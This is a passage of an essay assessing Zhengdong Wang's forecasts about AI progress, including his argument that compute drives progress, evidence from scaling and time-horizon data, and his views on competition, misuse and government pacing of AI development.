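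This is the clearest current evidence against Wang's optimistic conclusion, because the goal was explicit and the score was a number. He could answer that the experiments were too slow and expensive to count as a fast evaluation, or that models had only just started attempting the task. The second answer is more convincing, given how quickly models beat RE-Bench.

Agents have also struggled where the goal is less explicit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days from the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent completed substantial engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. As Wang would have predicted, agents have done better where the goal is a set score. MLE-bench, for example, sets agents tasks from machine learning competitions. The top result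 there was 17% in October 2024, and by February 2026 it had reached 64%.

The companies' own reports differ. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

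Both reports could be accurate. Anthropic was estimating who led the work, and DeepMind was measuring how fast its models improved. The bottleneck argument from Wang's 2023 essay explains how who leads the work can change a lot while the speed of improvement hardly changes. If people still had to do the other 74% of the work at their old speed, and every project needed both parts in fixed proportion, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast.

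DeepMind's report is harder to reconcile with later remarks by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory's daily operations. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But FutureSearch (2026) notes that the safety document for the company's Gemini 4 Argon model lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer work in mind, or he may have been using the term loosely. Wang used it loosely himself in 2024, when he noted that AI generated a quarter of Google's new code and joked that Gemini was, in a sense, already improving itself.

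### Novels and courts

Wang predicted that AI would master each step of writing a classic novel but still fall short of writing one. He had noticed that OpenAI's o1 model was far better than its predecessor at mathematics, code and science but barely better on a school English exam. Laboratories may have put more effort into subjects where a computer can check the answer, in which case the exam result is only weak evidence of a limit on AI.

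Two years is too short for a new novel to become a classic, so this prediction could not yet have failed. *2023 in AI predictions* records a bolder forecast by Elon Musk, who said in November 2023 that AI would write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, among other feats, in less than three years. That deadline has passed, but readers have no agreed test of whether he was right, which is the difficulty Wang described.

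Wang has since put less weight on quality. In the Dialectic interview, he conceded that a machine might write something readers enjoy more, but said people could still choose to value the human version because someone spent part of a short life writing it. Unlike his prediction, this position can't be refuted by better AI writing, but in taking it he also gives up the claim that AI will fall short as a writer.

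His prediction about courts was a reply to Amodei, who hoped AI would make legal decisions more impartial by making broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. Wang predicted that this would not happen in Amodei's lifetime. The forecast could therefore remain unresolved for decades, though one legal system that adopted AI judgement and kept the public's trust would refute it.

Wang's reason is that people do not trust one another's definitions of justice. But people have never agreed on a definition, and they still accept human judges' rulings they disagree with, largely because they accept the procedure, in which a judge gives reasons, the losing side can appeal, and someone answers for mistakes. An AI court might earn acceptance the same way without anyone first writing an evaluation for justice. It would need to persuade the losing side that the procedure was fair, and a high score for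 consistency would not be enough.

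## The 2025 letter: computing power as the cause of progress

Wang's optimistic conclusion in 2024 depended on compute getting cheaper, but compute was not yet his subject. He opened the *2024 letter* by noting that laboratories had spent the year emphasising their models' abilities, such as handling very long inputs, over their size. In his letter of 30 December 2025 he returned to scale, arguing that growth in compute is the main cause of AI progress, and that this growth has lasted so long that a slowdown would be stranger than its continuation.

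Part of Wang's evidence comes from his own experience. According to Erdscribe's summary of the letter, he gave a DeepMind agent that acts in a simulated world about a thousand times more compute, and was shocked when it did things he could not explain having taught it. Training compute grows four to five times a year, according to the summary. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes between four and five years, about as long as Wang had worked at DeepMind by then.

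The story does not isolate compute as the cause, since data and methods also change over such a period. SIMA 2, for instance, needed deliberate training in 3D worlds. But its team started from a Gemini model already trained with a great deal of compute, so the special training supplemented scale rather than replacing it.

### The trends

Wang combines three trends. The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year for 15 years, and chips have improved exponentially for 50 years. Better chips make compute cheaper, more compute lowers a model's prediction error, and models with lower error have tended to complete longer tasks.

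Scaling laws describe the middle step. In a typical one, the error equals E + A/C^a, where C is compute, E is the error that no model can remove, and A and a are measured constants. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%. The law predicts the error but not which abilities will come with it, so it does not explain why researchers have observed that a 29% cut can turn a clumsy agent into a shocking one.

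Wang then extends the trend back before computers. In a passage reprinted on a reader's blog as *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang*, he discusses Herbert Simon, who won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics. Simon treated companies as information processors with limited cognitive power. Companies also have learning curves, meaning that unit costs fall predictably as they produce more. Wang suggests that people organised themselves into better information processors long before they built computers, and that the trend might go back 400 years, to the first joint stock corporations.

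Simon's work supports comparing companies to computers, but he did not claim that companies process exponentially more information each decade. He studied the computational limits on decision makers in organisations before he worked with computers, according to *Herbert A. Simon*, a biography on the IEEE Computer Society's history site. He was explaining how people cope with those limits. Nobody has a unit that measures the computing power of both a seventeenth-century trading company and a chip.

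The extension matters because the end of an older trend would be more surprising. If we know only that a trend has lasted T years, and have no reason to think it is near its beginning or end, a simple rule gives it a T/(T + Y) chance of lasting another Y years. A 15-year trend then has a 94% chance of lasting one more year but only a 50% chance of lasting 15 more. For a 400-year trend, the chance of 15 more years is 96%. Wang's inference is therefore good for the next year or two, but over longer periods it depends heavily on whether the 400-year trend is real.

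### Albanie and Moravec

Dahl, who interviewed Wang for Dialectic, calls this argument Wang's "compute theory of everything." The phrase comes from Samuel Albanie, a colleague of Wang's who works on evaluations and used it in the subtitle of his own year-end essay, *Reflections on 2025* (2025). *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, credits Albanie with coining it. Albanie recommends Wang's writing on the topic, and the essayist Gwern's website lists their two pieces next to each other in its *'RL scaling' directory*, both tagged "Learning to Feel the AGI."

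Albanie traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the human optic nerve performs about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second, more than a million times as many as Stanford's computers could perform. He concluded that AI researchers were disappointed because their machines were too weak. In 1998 he added that AI tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s.

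Moravec's history is close to a natural experiment. Computers improved greatly between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines, so a typical researcher had about one million instructions per second throughout. Progress was slow. In the extracts that MBI Deep Dives reprints, Moravec says the power available to a single AI program then rose to 500 million instructions per second by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. One program ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

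This is better evidence than Wang's 400-year trend because it covers a period when compute did not grow and AI made little progress. It isn't conclusive, since funding agencies had lost interest in AI during the same decades, and tight budgets limit other parts of research as well as hardware.

The two essays differ most in how they apply the theory. Albanie hopes that AI will help Britain make decisions. He gives the example of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, where rules require fish protection that will cost about £700 million. One of the protective measures, an underwater sound system, should save 0.083 salmon a year. In their 2023 essay, Ramani and Wang treated such rules as a reason to expect AI to spread slowly. Albanie expects AI to help remove them, but he doesn't explain why the people who wrote the rules would take its advice.

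### Setting one's own test

Wang doesn't expect a chart to convince anyone. In the Dialectic interview he advises people to pick a problem they know very well, predict how AI will do on it, and watch the prediction fail. He did this for five years, choosing problems on which he thought he would notice if a model cheated. Albanie also thinks engineers come to believe in scale only when its results shock them in a field they know too well to be easily impressed. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised computer vision systems when, in early 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute beat his approach, and he spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock.

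A private test is useful because developers can't train on a problem they have never seen, and an expert can recognise good work that no marking scheme describes. But a failed prediction is partly evidence about the person who made it. People whom AI failed to surprise also have less reason to write about it, which creates a selection effect.

Recording probabilities in advance and counting the successes would make Wang's test more informative. Suppose a chemist lists ten problems and gives AI a 10% chance of solving each within a year. She should expect about one success. If her estimates were right and the problems independent, four or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so four successes would be strong evidence that she had underestimated AI. But they wouldn't show whether compute, better data or a new method was responsible. Wang's test is therefore much better support for his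 claim that progress will surprise people than for his claim about its cause.

### Limits to growth

Money is the most predictable limit. If chips double in capacity every two years, as Moravec reported for the post-war decades, they multiply compute by about 1.4 a year. To multiply it by four to five, developers also have to roughly triple the hardware they use each year, or run it for longer. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $243 billion after five years of tripling, and after eleven it would cost more than the world now produces in a year. In *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*, Qian relays a similar objection about energy, that demand for compute grows exponentially while the supply of electricity can grow only linearly.

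Rising prices may make this worse. In an essay summarised by Jack Clark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that demand from AI could make compute more than ten times as expensive in the coming years.

According to Erdscribe's summary, Wang replies that the trend has looked finished many times, but human ingenuity has always extended it. Chip makers did keep finding new techniques as old ones ran out. But ingenuity can't keep tripling spending forever, so compute growth will probably slow within about a decade unless AI itself greatly enlarges the economy. It is unclear how capable AI will become before that slowdown.

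Henry thought the slowdown had already come, writing in *2025 in review* that the benefits of scaling had quickly plateaued and that the best models felt much the same in December as in January. That may be true of short everyday questions, but models improved a lot on longer tasks. Albanie cites METR's estimates that the best model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, rose from roughly five minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, though the later figure has a wide margin of error. This is nearly six doublings in less than two years, or one about every four months, much faster than the seven-month trend in Wang's letter.

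Progress continued in 2026. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) noted that an index of more than 40 benchmarks was still rising that May, and that models had gone from passing a bar exam in 2023 to finding previously unknown flaws in software.

Newer time horizons are hard to measure. A year after the late-2025 estimate, the seven-month trend would put the time horizon at about 16 hours and the four-month trend at about 39. METR would need many tasks of that length to tell which trend was right, and its existing set was nearly saturated by February 2026. The Information reported that models can now work on a task for hours or days, and that testing them can therefore take as long. Running time differs from time horizon, though, because a slow model may spend a day on something a person finishes in an hour.

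### Compute or better methods

Another objection accepts that progress is fast but attributes less of it to compute. In a forum comment in *mp's shortform*, mp credits much of the progress in 2025 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. By this account, the compute used for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, made its first large jump since 2023 only in late 2025. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, but researchers had to find a way to make it work.

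*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) goes further. Laboratories put enormous effort into building practice environments and recording skilled people at work, which the essay treats as a sign that models still lack a human ability to learn. Its best example is robotics. A person needs very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough, but the robots still need a better learner.

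Wang's employer, DeepMind, has published a similar view. In June 2026 its co-founder Shane Legg and colleagues released *From AGI to ASI*, a report on how AI might go from human level to far beyond it. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, Legg and his colleagues credit scale with most of the past decade's progress but doubt that scaling up the current approach is enough for AGI. They list six possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of good text within this decade and the risk that models may recombine human concepts without being able to invent new ones. They suggest that a model trained only on what people knew before Newton would struggle to arrive at general relativity.

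Wang could answer that invention may itself be a kind of search. In the Dialectic interview, he discusses Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that looked like genius. He suspects it would look obvious to anyone who had examined the millions of alternatives. This answer works well for Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. But physics before Newton had no score to measure whether a search was getting closer to relativity, and Wang himself argued in 2024 that AI falls short where people cannot state the goal.

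Evidence bearing directly on the dispute came in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further multiplication of compute reduces error by less.

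Compute alone can hardly explain this. Under the scaling law above, a sevenfold faster fall requires raising compute's yearly growth factor to at least the seventh power, from fourfold to at least 16,000-fold. The jump in late 2025 was tenfold to twentyfold by mp's account, or about two years of ordinary growth at most. Progress since early 2026, at seven times the old speed, adds up to around six years' worth, so the jump explains perhaps a third of it. Better methods or better data probably explain most of the rest. Since the test text was code, some of the gain may also come from a greater emphasis on code in training.

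The finding therefore supports Wang's forecast that progress would continue but weakens his explanation for it. He could reply that compute is still the underlying cause, because researchers and AI agents find new methods by running huge numbers of experiments. That is plausible, and DeepMind partly credited more compute when a Gemini 4 model scored above its trend in October. But if compute gets credit for every method found with a computer, no result could count against the theory. A fairer test would compare the progress of laboratories with similar amounts of compute.

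Wang also works for Google, which sells compute and gains if customers and investors believe that more of it is always worth buying. Albanie's agreement does little to answer this concern, since he is Wang's colleague. The time-horizon data are better support because METR, which collected them, doesn't sell compute. Legg and his co-authors also show that people can work at Google without thinking scale is enough.

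### Effects on society

Wang separates first-order effects, which are changes in AI itself, from second-order effects, which are the resulting changes in society. According to Erdscribe's summary, he is fairly confident about the first-order effects and expects models to become more general and cheaper to run. He thinks the effects on democracy, schools, jobs and international politics are much harder to foresee, and that AI researchers should not dominate the discussion of them.

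Wang takes an example from the investor Peter Thiel, who complains that Elon Musk predicts a billion humanoid robots within ten years but still worries about government budget deficits. That many robots would produce enough growth to make the deficits unimportant. Musk may sensibly be hedging against being wrong about the robots. Thiel's complaint applies better to people who are certain of the technology but have not changed any of their other expectations.

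Wang's employer agrees that outsiders are needed. The DeepMind Institute, which the company set up to publish essays on AGI, calls for "interdisciplinary thinking" and has published an assessment of eleven economic policies.

But the two kinds of effect are more connected than Wang's scheme suggests. Voters who lose their jobs may oppose new data centres, and governments may restrict research. Wallstreetcn reports that Legg and his co-authors count deliberate slowing among their six bottlenecks. The confident forecast about AI therefore depends partly on the social forecast that Wang considers so difficult.

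### Timelines, misuse and competition

In the Dialectic interview, Wang says the only change in his timeline that mattered to him was coming to expect AGI within his lifetime. He was still at school in 2015, so that forecast may cover more than half a century.

The AI Futures Project makes far more specific forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are compatible with Wang's, but he and the group disagree about the mechanism. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Wang calls recursive self-improvement "just some kind of meta-search" and thinks it postpones the harder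 question of what makes a good evaluation. If he is right, faster research will help most where the goal is already clear, and the step from replacing AI researchers to beating every kind of expert could take longer than the group expects.

Wang worries more about malicious people misusing AI than about machines escaping human control. He worries even more that individuals will lose their liberty if a few people or companies come to control the technology. He proposes "a lot of competition" as a safeguard, and says pluralism may be what he values most.

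Competition limits what any one company can demand of its customers or its government, but it also increases the risk of misuse, his other worry. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance in a given year of releasing a model that criminals can put to catastrophic use. The yearly risk that at least one does so is 5% with one developer and about 40% with ten. His theory of progress also makes competition a less reliable safeguard, because if compute drives progress and the leaders must triple their hardware every year, fewer and fewer companies can afford to compete.

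Competition can also make every company less careful. Two rivals might each want three more months to test their next models. If only one waits, it loses customers, and the public is hardly safer because the other's model is already on sale. So both release early, although both would have preferred to wait. An agreement that binds both would solve the problem, but neither can impose one on the other.

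Employees inside the laboratories made such a request in July 2026. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Clark, about 1,337 people signed it, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They have an unusually close view of the race, and many would lose money if it slowed.

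Wang's fear of concentrated power is a good reason to be careful about how a government paces AI development. Officials who can decide which company may train a model have great power themselves, and expensive rules favour large companies. But pacing doesn't require a monopoly. A government could set the same testing period for every developer above a certain size and let them compete on everything else, which would keep most of the pluralism Wang values and remove the reward for skipping the tests. This would work only if rivals abroad accepted the same limits and inspectors could verify compliance.
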